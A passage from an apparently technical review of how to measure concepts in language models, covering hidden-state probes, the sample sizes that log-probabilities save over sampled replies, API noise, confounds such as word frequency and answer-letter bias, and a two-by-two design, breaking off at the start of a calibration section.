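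The order reversed for plausibility, where log-probabilities did better than the grammaticality probe on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe detects grammar in particular. The result also shows that a probe detects only the property its training labels pick out. Someone studying whether a model distinguishes plausible events from implausible ones would do better with log-probabilities than with this probe, and would need different labels to train a probe for plausibility.

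### Objections to hidden-state probes

A probe can perform well because of structure in the hidden states or because of its own capacity to fit the labels, which *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes as a problem of attribution. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. If it learns them nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real task is little evidence of structure in the hidden states. Wang and colleagues have another defence, because they trained their probe on crudely damaged English and tested it on subtler errors. With Gemma 2 9B, the English-trained probe also ranked Swedish sentences better than log-probabilities did, at 0.83 against 0.66.

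The probe may also detect a different property that correlates with the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85 percent accuracy but may be recognising individual words. A probe for "bird" might similarly recognise names that often occur near "feathers" or "nest", just as the five-word counter picked up typicality from word statistics. Villuri and colleagues found that when models generated their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes did. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result across questions, but found that hidden states still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers within each question, so their result is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

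Even a probe that reads the right property may find something the model does not use. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain information that is left over from earlier processing and that no later computation uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about it and the model can exploit that information. A successful probe shows that a classifier can exploit the information, but to find out whether the model does, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes accordingly.

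The objection is especially relevant when hidden states contain two conflicting signals. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), one probe identified the correct answer more often than the model did, while another predicted the option the model would choose, often with more than 90 percent accuracy. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) likewise found separate directions for whether a mathematical problem is solvable and whether the model will say it is. If a model's hidden states mark penguins as birds but the model consistently sorts them with fish, the first signal may not be its concept of a penguin. If a concept is whatever guides sorting and inference, the signal that predicts the model's sorting is the better candidate.

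When a probe recovers the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong, the output probabilities may also contain that information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point about a task in which a model reads a list of names and duties and must then recall one person's duty. The right duty may be the second most probable answer, which would appear in the log-probabilities but not in the generated text. Researchers should therefore compare a probe with the log-probabilities before they conclude that information is missing from the model's output.

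### What outputs can still support

A difference in outputs is good evidence of an internal difference. The model computes its log-odds from the final hidden state, so if two prompts produce clearly different log-odds for the same pair of tokens, their final hidden states must differ in the direction that the pair measures. If "can fly" is much more probable after "A robin" than after "A penguin", the model represents the two differently in some way. The difference may concern flight or only which words tend to occur together, and we can tell which only to the extent that the test items rule out other explanations. Equal log-odds don't show that the hidden states are the same, because very different hidden states can produce them.

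If two models give clearly different probabilities in the same contexts, their final layers cannot be equivalent, but models that give similar probabilities may still organise a concept differently.

Outputs can support causal claims about the effects of the input. A researcher can describe an invented animal, change only whether it flies, and measure the change in the log-odds of "bird" over "mammal". A consistent shift across many such descriptions would show that information about flight affects how the model classifies animals. It would not show which layer combines the facts, or whether the model classifies penguins by the same process.

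Claims that a model lacks a concept are much weaker. If a model's text and log-probabilities both fail to separate birds that fly from birds that don't, the researcher can conclude only that the distinction did not affect those outputs for those prompts. A different prompt might reveal it. For example, Qwen3 0.6B's accuracy on the logic problems rose from 50 to 82 percent when the prompt included four worked examples.

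## How many samples one log-probability replaces

People who prefer log-probabilities also argue that they save requests, because one request returns a number that can otherwise only be estimated from many sampled replies. The number of replies needed depends mostly on how rare the answer is, and on whether the study concerns a single item or an average over many.

### The arithmetic of sampled answers

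Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability *p*, and a researcher samples *n* independent replies, scoring each as 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it does not. The score of a single reply has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* replies divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error of the sampled frequency:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

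For an answer with probability 0.02, 100 replies give a standard error of 0.014, which is 70 percent of the quantity being estimated.

Comparing two contexts takes far more. Say "fish" has probability 0.02 after one description of a penguin and 0.03 after a second description that mentions swimming. A researcher who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level needs, for each context,

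$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0291)}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

replies. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a difference must exceed to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that makes this happen four times in five. An interface that returns log-probabilities gives −3.91 for the first context and −3.51 for the second, from one request each, as long as "fish" is in the returned list. The difference is visible at once, up to the noise in the returned values.

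Whether rare answers are harder to estimate by sampling depends on the scale. If an answer has probability *p* and we draw *n* samples, the standard error of its estimated log-odds against all other replies is roughly 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). This grows as *p* approaches 0 or 1, while the standard error of the estimated probability shrinks.

| Probability of the answer | Replies for a standard error of 0.1 in the log-odds | Replies for a standard error of 0.01 in the probability |
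|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1,100 | 900 |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 5,100 | 200 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 100,000 | 10 |

A few hundred replies are enough for someone who only wants to know what users will read, since almost nobody sees an answer with probability 0.001 or 0.0001. Someone comparing how much more likely a model is to answer "bird" than "fish" for penguins and for robins needs the log-odds, and for these the advantage of log-probabilities is very large when an answer is rare. It is equally large near certainty, because a model that answers "bird" 99.9 percent of the time gives all other answers combined 0.1 percent of the time. According to a table by Braun and colleagues, a researcher needs 30 matching replies out of 30 to show with 95 percent confidence that a model gives an answer at least 90 percent of the time, and 300 out of 300 to show that it does so at least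 99 percent of the time.

### Why identical requests return different values

The returned log-probabilities are a little random too. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and the log-probability of each token fluctuated around its average. Token sampling does not explain this, because the model computes the probabilities before the decoder picks a token.

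*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) attributes much of the variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, a machine that kept only three significant digits would get 1,000 if it added 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. Other users' requests can therefore alter the last digits of a researcher's result. Successive requests may also go to different machines. OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs.

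*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much probabilities varied across several types of chip and several batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This difference may partly result from measuring the variation in probability rather than in log-odds. A small shift *δ* in the log-odds changes the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*, so a shift of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.025 and a probability of 0.02 by only 0.002. Noise that was equally large everywhere in log-odds would therefore produce the same pattern, and the log-odds of a rare answer would then be no steadier than those of any other answer.

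Even so, the noise would have to be very large to cancel the advantage. If the returned log-probability of "fish" had a standard deviation of 0.1 from call to call, a version of the formula above gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 2 \times 0.1^2}{(3.91 - 3.51)^2} \approx 1$$

call per context. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it would take about nine calls, which is still a long way from 3,800 replies.

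When the returned probability varies between calls, repeating the request and averaging the results reduces the noise. Braun and colleagues average the answer's probability over calls, while Chauvin and colleagues average its log-probability. If two calls return probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, the first method gives 0.02 and the second gives the equivalent of 0.017. Averaging probabilities is better for estimating how often users will receive an answer, and averaging log-probabilities or log-odds is better for comparing contexts. The two methods give nearly the same result when the noise is small. Alternating between the contexts, rather than finishing one before starting the other, also helps because a busy server or an unannounced update is then likely to affect both.

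Braun and colleagues also give a guaranteed lower limit for the average that holds for any pattern of noise between 0 and 1. For 30 calls, this limit is 0.22 below the observed average, so it's useless for an answer with probability 0.02. The ordinary standard error of the repeated values will usually be more informative.

### Detecting a changed model from one letter

The most direct evidence on how much information log-probabilities carry comes from the test that Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor endpoints. In full, it has four steps:

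1. Send "x" to each of two versions of a model *N* times, and record the log-probabilities returned for the first token of the reply.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each version, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. Average those differences over all the tokens to get one number, *S*.
4. Pool the 2*N* results, split them at random into two groups of *N*, and recompute *S*. Repeat this many times.

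The *p*-value is the share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one. This *permutation test* requires almost no assumptions about the shape of the noise, but it does require a few repeats. With three calls per version, there are 20 ways to split the results. Swapping the two groups leaves *S* unchanged, so the *p*-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10. With four calls per version, there are 70 splits and the minimum is about 0.03.

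To test the method, the researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 290 in all. Some copies were trained for another 1 to 512 steps, some had a fraction of their parameters removed, and some had random noise added to their parameters. The researchers then compared their method with two that use generated text. One compares accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, and the other compares 50-token replies to 25 prompts, position by position. Every test used ten outputs per prompt from each version. The AUC in the table is the chance that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself, so guessing scores 0.5.

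| Method | Replies per test | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 20 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 2,000 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparison of sampled text | 500 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for running each method's prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Prompts longer than "x" improved the AUC by only about 0.01.

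The intervals for the first two methods overlap substantially, so the overall AUC is weak evidence that log-probabilities detect more than algebra questions do. The difference is clearer for small changes: log-probabilities reached an AUC of 0.9 when a model had lost about one parameter in a thousand, while the algebra questions reached it only at a loss of one in sixteen and the text comparison at a loss of one half. All three methods performed poorly at detecting LoRA, a kind of extra training that changes the model much less than full fine-tuning does.

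The cost ratio of more than 2,000 to 1 overstates the contribution of the log-probabilities themselves, because most of the algebra method's cost comes from the text of the questions and neither competing method sampled replies to "x".

The test also detects changes in a model, not concepts. A significant result shows that two distributions differ, but not what caused the difference. A researcher can use the same procedure to compare the log-probability of "bird" after two descriptions of a penguin, but any two descriptions will give somewhat different values, so with enough calls almost every comparison will be significant. The size of a shift therefore matters more than its significance, and even a precisely measured shift may reflect something other than the concept. Researchers studying concepts can still treat returned values as samples around an average, and the finding that a few cheap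 calls can reveal very small shifts still applies.

### One item or an average over many

Studies of concepts usually report an average over many items, and for averages the advantage shrinks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out by how much. His subject is test scores, but the reasoning covers any probe that scores its items between 0 and 1. He treats the items as a random draw from all the items the researcher could have written. If *xᵢ* is the expected score on item *i* and *σᵢ²* is the variance between replies to that item, then *n* items with *K* replies each give an average score with variance

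$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}$$

Using the probability of the right answer as the score removes the second term but not the first, because the score doesn't depend on which reply the model gives. In Miller's example, the probability of a right answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so Var(*x*) is 1/12 and the average *σᵢ²* is 1/6. Using probabilities then cuts the variance by two thirds compared with scoring one reply per item.

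Three times as many items with one reply each would do as well as log-probabilities. So one log-probability replaces about three replies here, compared with thousands in the "fish" comparison. If new items are difficult to write, sampling ten replies per item brings the standard error to within 10 percent of what probabilities achieve. In another example from Miller, which compares two models on 198 questions, going from one reply per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, probabilities would lower it to about 6.6.

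Miller recommends token probabilities when the model can answer in its first token without writing out its reasoning, and repeated sampling otherwise. With a reasoning model, the probability of the answer varies with the reasoning that came before it. He warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier replies. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0, which in his example triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. In the penguin case, 0.02 and 0.03 would both become 0.

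Similar items add less information than the same number of independent items. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Concept probes often group items in the same way. Ivanova and colleagues, for example, built several items from each template, and more exact log-probabilities would not remove the effect of that grouping.

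### Where sampling does better

The same answer can be phrased in many ways. A model might write that penguins are flightless, that they cannot fly, or that they swim instead of flying, and no researcher could list every version and add up the probabilities. It is easier to read 100 replies and count those that make the point. If 30 do, the estimate is 30% with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which is precise enough for many purposes.

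Long replies raise a related problem, since no one token carries a property such as treating the penguin as an unusual bird. Token probabilities can still make the sample go further. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, estimated how often a phrase *w* turns up in a model's writing. Instead of counting the phrase in *M* sampled texts, they added up the probability that it would begin at each position *t*, given the text *y* so far:

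$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{t} p\left(w \mid y^{(m)}_{<t}\right)$$

A text that never contains "flightless bird" still contributes to the estimate, because the model could have written the phrase at several points. A small correction covers phrases that the model splits into tokens in an unusual way. With GPT-2, for half of the 3,700 phrases whose precision could be measured well enough, this method matched the precision of counting with at most 1.3 percent of the computation. The method helped most with rare phrases, and the longest ones never appeared in four million sampled texts.

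This requires the probability of every token in the phrase at every position, so with a closed interface it works only for single-token words on the list the interface returns. The gain was also much smaller for a property of the whole text. When Re and colleagues estimated the distribution of a readability score, they reduced the variance of an existing sampling method by about 12 percent.

When an interface returns no probabilities, sampling is the only way to estimate them. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses sampling to test whether a text was in a model's training data, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. For each word of the text, the researchers gave the model everything before that word and asked *M* times for only the next word. The share of replies that match the real word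 estimates its probability, and the average of the logarithms of these estimates is the text's score.

With ten requests per word, the estimate can only take steps of 0.1. A word that appears in none of the ten gets a log-probability of −18.4, from a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Niu and colleagues therefore give partial credit for near misses. A separate embedding model, which turns words into vectors, measures the similarity of each sampled word to the real one, and the credit is

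$$K = \exp\left(\frac{\text{similarity} - 1}{\tau}\right)$$

where *τ* sets how quickly the credit falls off. In their tests on closed models, *τ* was 0.1.

The smoothing suits their purpose but would be a serious mistake in a concept probe. Suppose the embedding model gave "bird" and "fish" a similarity of 0.6, and a chat model answered "bird" every time. The estimate for "fish" would be exp(−4), or 0.018, whether the chat model's real probability was 0.02 or 0.0002, because it would depend only on the embedding model's similarity score. A study of concepts should count exact matches, even though this requires more samples.

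Exact matches can work reasonably well with enough requests. On the open model Pythia 6.9B, with 100 samples per word, they ranked a training text above another text 58 to 65 percent of the time, depending on length, compared with 60 to 65 percent for the model's real log-probabilities. The full method, which also compares the effects of placing other texts in front, reached about 85 percent on Pythia. With only ten samples per word, it reached 66 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5, 78 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 91 percent on GPT-5 Chat. On these closed models, however, the sampled frequencies come from instructing the model to supply the next word, and Hu and Levy found that answers to such instructions can differ from a model's direct predictions.

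The 240 short texts in the closed-model test had 7,898 words to score, each in three contexts. Sampling ten times for each word in each context took about 237,000 requests per model and cost $78 for Gemini, $241 for Claude and $267 for GPT-5 Chat. At the same price per request, detecting a change in the probability of "fish" from 0.02 to 0.03 would take about 7,600 requests and cost between $2.50 and $8.50, or less with shorter prompts. A probe with several hundred such comparisons would cost hundreds or thousands of dollars for each model.

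## What a probability difference measures besides the concept

A precise log-probability can still be a poor measure of a concept. After "A penguin is a", a model may give "bird" a much higher log-probability than "seabird" because it treats penguins mainly as birds, or just because "bird" is the more common word. Word frequency is one of several confounds that can change a score even when the model's treatment of penguins stays the same.

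### Word frequency, length and spaces

Common words tend to get higher probabilities in almost any context, because the training text contains more of them. One remedy is to subtract the log-probability that a word's overall frequency would predict. The *syntactic log-odds ratio*, or SLOR, does this for every token of a string and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \left[\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) - \log p(x_i)\right]$$

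Here *p(xᵢ)* is the token's share of all text. Suppose "bird" has a probability of 0.90 after "A penguin is a" and makes up one token in 20,000, while "seabird" has a probability of 0.004 and makes up one in five million. Their log-probabilities differ by 5.4, but their SLOR scores are 9.8 and 9.9, so frequency accounts for the whole gap. Outsiders don't know the token frequencies in a closed model's training text. Hu and colleagues lacked them even for the open models they tested, so they estimated them from a million documents in a public collection of web text.

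Longer strings usually score lower because every extra token adds a log-probability of zero or less. Dividing the total by the number of tokens is a common remedy, but it favours words that the tokenizer splits. If "ostr" has a log-probability of −6.0 and "ich" then has −0.01, "ostrich" averages about −3.0. An equally probable bird name that is a single token would score about −6.0 and appear 20 times less likely.

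Spaces can also affect the result, because many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word. If the researcher's prompt ends with a space, the model must continue with the form of the word that has no leading space, which rarely follows a separate space in the training data. It is safer to end the prompt without a space and score the form that includes one.

### Competition between synonyms

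A model spreads its probability over every way of expressing an answer, but a researcher who supplies the options usually scores only one wording of each. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) is named after this problem. In one of its examples, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. But it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada", because people seldom write "U.S. of A."

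They correct for this by subtracting the answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt, which sets up the same kind of answer without the content of the question:

$$\text{score}(\text{answer}) = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The score measures how much more probable the question makes the answer than the neutral prompt does. Suppose the question is the unfinished sentence "Penguins keep warm with their thick", the neutral prompt is "Animals keep warm with their thick", and the options are "plumage" and "fur". Given the question, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "feathers", which is not an option, and little to either option.

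| | "plumage" | "fur" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the penguin prompt | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Probability after the neutral prompt | 0.0005 | 0.40 |
| Log-probability after the penguin prompt | −4.61 | −3.22 |
| Corrected score | 3.00 | −2.30 |

The raw log-probabilities favour "fur", and the corrected scores favour "plumage". The corrected result depends heavily on the neutral prompt. If that prompt were "Birds keep warm with their thick", with probabilities of 0.02 for "plumage" and 0.01 for "fur", the corrected scores would be −0.69 for "plumage" and 1.39 for "fur", so they would favour "fur" too. This prompt would also change what the scores measure, because they would compare penguins with birds in general.

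Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 16 sets of questions. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction was best or tied for best on ten sets. The table gives that model's accuracy on five sets, in percent.

| Questions | Log-probability | Average per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
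| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the correction fails on HellaSwag and ARC Easy because it removes useful information contained in an answer's own probability. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange in themselves, and many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases.

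The researchers also avoided the competition between wordings altogether by reversing the order, so that they scored the same words after each explanation. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, although the two explain the closure equally well. When "the bar closed" was scored after each explanation instead, its log-probability was about −12 both times. Because the scored words were the same for every option, the three scoring methods had to agree, and the largest GPT-3 got 83.6 percent of the reversed COPA questions right with each.

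The correction also introduces a bias. For a fixed question, it ranks answers by how probable the question would be given each answer. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that this lowers the score of any answer that suits many questions. In a concept probe, it would penalise "bird", which answers many questions about animals, and favour "seabird". On a closed interface, the word must also appear in the returned list after both prompts, and "plumage", with a probability of 0.0005, could easily be missing after the neutral prompt.

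### Listing the options in the prompt

A simpler way to reduce competition is to show the model the options, which encourages it to use their exact wording. Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when competition can no longer change the result. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities of the two leading options and *M* is the total for all the options, the leader is safe when

$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2$$

because even if all the remaining probability belonged to synonyms of the second option, it could not overtake the first. In the plumage example, the remaining probability is 0.95 and the gap is 0.03, so the raw ranking is not safe at all. If the prompt listed both words and the model then gave "plumage" 0.90 and "fur" 0.06, the remainder would be 0.04 and the gap 0.84.

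Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether accuracy rises when models put more probability on the answer options, using six models from 2022 or earlier. With lettered options and one worked example, all six put nearly all their probability on the letters, but accuracy did not always increase. Across prompts for MMLU, the rank correlation between total option probability and accuracy was −0.84 for OPT 30B, a base model, but 1.00 for Flan-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, both instruction-tuned.

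In a test of the prompt's parts, showing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0 to 67 percent on average but changed accuracy by only about 6 points. Adding the question raised the total by about 3 points and accuracy by about 12. The model gets the form of the answer mostly from the options, whereas its ranking of them depends more on the question. A high total therefore rules out competition as the cause of a result but is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

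For instruction-tuned models, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend showing lettered options and leaving out the correction, because the correction generally lowered the accuracy of their two strongest models. This advice probably suits today's closed chat models too, although showing the options also reveals which distinction the researcher has in mind.

### Letters and positions

A model may prefer the letter A, or whichever option comes first, regardless of what the option says. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question and measured accuracy again, in percent:

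| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

The preferred letter differed between models, even within a family that shared its training data, so no general adjustment is possible.

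To separate a preference for letters from a preference for positions, the researchers calculated a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be C, lowered it only to 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option lowered it to 1.0, so this model's preference was mostly for letters. Some of the other 19 models still clearly preferred certain positions.

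Showing each option under each letter cancels both preferences. Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for that letter multiplied by its belief in the option. On the log scale the two add up, which makes the case of two options easy to solve. Suppose the log-odds of A over B is 3.0 when A is "bird" and B is "fish", and −1.0 after the researcher swaps them. Then

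- preference for "bird" over "fish" = (3.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 2.0
- preference for A over B = (3.0 − 1.0) / 2 = 1.0

Rotating four options through four orders puts each option under each letter once and takes fewer requests than running all 24 orders. Zheng and colleagues saved more requests by estimating the model's preference for certain letters on a small share of the questions, such as 5 percent, and using that estimate to adjust the results for the rest.

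These models are from 2023, and the bias may be larger or smaller in current ones. But Ahnert and colleagues found instability in newer open models, which is reason enough to run every lettered item with its options in more than one order.

### The message and its form

The probability of a whole sentence also depends on how likely anyone is to want to express its meaning. Hu and colleagues formalise this for grammar. They treat a string *s* as the product of a message *m* and a variable *g*, which records whether the writer expressed the message grammatically:

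$$P(s) = \sum_{m} \sum_{g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Suppose writers make errors with a small probability *ε*. Let *s* be a grammatical sentence and *s′* a version of it with one error, and let both express the same message. Under some further assumptions, Hu and colleagues derive

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

where *A* is roughly constant and depends on how many errors are possible and how probable the neighbouring messages are. When the researcher subtracts one from the other, log *P(m)* cancels and only the cost of the error remains. If the messages differ, their difference stays in the result. A model may then give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about an unnamed man much more often than about someone called Cordelia.

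Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences became less similar in meaning. The difference in log-probability also correlated with how much more acceptable people found the grammatical sentence. This second correlation was weaker for less similar pairs in English, but the much smaller Chinese set showed no clear trend.

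They then mixed all the English sentences together. Raw log-probability and four adjusted versions of it, including SLOR, each ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one no more than 75 percent of the time. The same models ranked the grammatical sentence higher in about 80 percent of matched pairs.

The linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues regard such overlap as a failure of the method. They argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing its counterpart, so if probability revealed grammaticality, some threshold should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that overlap should be expected when messages vary. For raw probability, overlap is unavoidable, because grammatical sentences can be of any length. There are therefore infinitely many of them, and since their probabilities cannot add up to more than one,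 infinitely many must be less probable than any given ungrammatical string. Wang and colleagues, in their study of hidden states and grammaticality, give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table", a common error that is probably more likely than many long, correct sentences.

This defence of minimal pairs does not carry over directly to concepts. "Robins can fly" and "Penguins can fly" are both grammatical, so by the same approximation the difference in their log-probabilities is log *P(m₁)* − log *P(m₂)*. A concept test of this kind therefore measures only the difference in probability between the two messages, which is a confound in a grammar test. That may explain why log-probabilities do comparatively well on plausibility.

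However, the probability of a message depends on what people choose to write about as well as on whether it is true. People write about some animals more than others, and they leave out what everyone knows. Scoring only "can fly" after the animal's name, as Misra and colleagues did in COMPS, removes the effect of how often people mention the animal, but not the effect of what they find worth saying about it. A text about penguins may well mention flight because penguins cannot fly. No pair of concepts can be as well matched as a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical counterpart, so the researcher has to choose which differences to control for.

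### A two-by-two design

Crossing two concepts with two properties cancels most of the influences unrelated to the concept. Hu and Levy used the pair "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", whose last words differ in frequency as well as plausibility. Adding the same two endings after "The journalist released the" would show how much of the preference for "arrow" depends on the word "archer".

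For penguins and robins, invented log-probabilities might look like this:

| | "swim" | "fly" | "swim" minus "fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A penguin can" | −2.5 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| "A robin can" | −6.0 | −0.5 | −5.5 |

Subtracting the robin difference from the penguin difference gives a score of −0.6 − (−5.5) = 4.9, which means the odds of "swim" over "fly" are about 134 times higher for penguins than for robins. The first row alone suggests that the model associates penguins more with flying than with swimming.

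To see what cancels, write the log-probability of a word *w* after a context *c* as the sum of a part that depends only on the word, a part that depends only on the context, and a part that depends on the combination:

$$\log P(w \mid c) = \alpha(w) + \beta(c) + \gamma(w, c)$$

The subtraction within each row removes *β*, which includes any tendency of a context to spread its probability over many continuations. The subtraction between rows removes *α*, which includes the word's frequency, its length and any competition from synonyms that is the same in both contexts. Only the combinations remain:

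$$D = \gamma(\text{swim}, \text{penguin}) - \gamma(\text{fly}, \text{penguin}) - \gamma(\text{swim}, \text{robin}) + \gamma(\text{fly}, \text{robin})$$

The design also makes a neutral prompt unnecessary. If we applied Holtzman and colleagues' correction to all four cells, the neutral terms would cancel.

*D* is only a relative measure. It shows that the model links swimming with penguins more than with robins, but not whether the model treats penguins as able to fly. It also reflects every other reason why "penguin" and "swim" go together, such as how often they appear in the same sentence. Competing words can change *D* too if they are likely in only one of the contexts, as when "dive" lowers the probability of "swim" after "penguin" but not after "robin".

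Better items can reduce some of this. Researchers can describe invented animals in matched words, or choose items for which word association favours the wrong answer. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies the second idea to hidden-state probes for grammar. It fits a probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability should do no better than chance on new sentences.

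Several wordings are also necessary, because any one phrase may have associations of its own. With a closed chat model, a researcher could ask whether a penguin is better at swimming or flying, offer the answers as A and B in both orders, and do the same for a robin. Three wordings of the question would make 12 requests per item. If *D* were 4.9, 4.2 and 0.3 for the three wordings, the average of 3.1 would hide that the third shows almost no effect. The extra subtraction adds only a little noise. If each of the four log-probabilities had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of *D* would be 0.2.

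### Which confounds affect generated answers

Generated answers avoid only some of these problems. Counts of exact answers estimate the same probabilities, so they are just as sensitive to word frequency, length and competition between synonyms. Counting "feathers" and "plumage" as the same answer removes the competition between them.

Zheng and colleagues still found a preference for certain answer letters when they read GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers from its generated text. Telling the model to reason first reduced the imbalance between letters only from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU, and did not reduce it on ARC.

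A model's accuracy can depend on how probable the right answer is, even when the task has nothing to do with probability. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 tasks with a single correct result. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, and 13 percent when it was an improbable sequence of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was probable and 53 percent when it was improbable. In another example, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29, and McCoy and colleagues point out that 30 appears much more often in text.

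Reasoning reduced this effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated four of the tasks with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable, and it tended to use more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. So when the right answer is an unusual phrase, a wrong generated answer is weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept.

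The two-by-two design also works with frequencies of generated answers in place of probabilities. But measuring a combination as rare as "swim" in the robin row, which has a probability of about 0.0025, would take thousands of replies.

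## Calibration before and after post-training

A model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether a penguin is a bird. That number is a meaningful measure of uncertainty only if about 70 percent of the answers to which the model gives 0.7 are right. Base models often come close to this. *Post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into a chat product, can push the same probabilities towards 0 or 1, and nearly every closed model has gone through it.

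### Building a calibration curve

The researcher needs many questions with known answers. For each one, the option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. The researcher then sorts the questions into bins by confidence and works out the share of right answers in each bin. Here is an invented case with 100 questions of the form "Is this animal a bird?":

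| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
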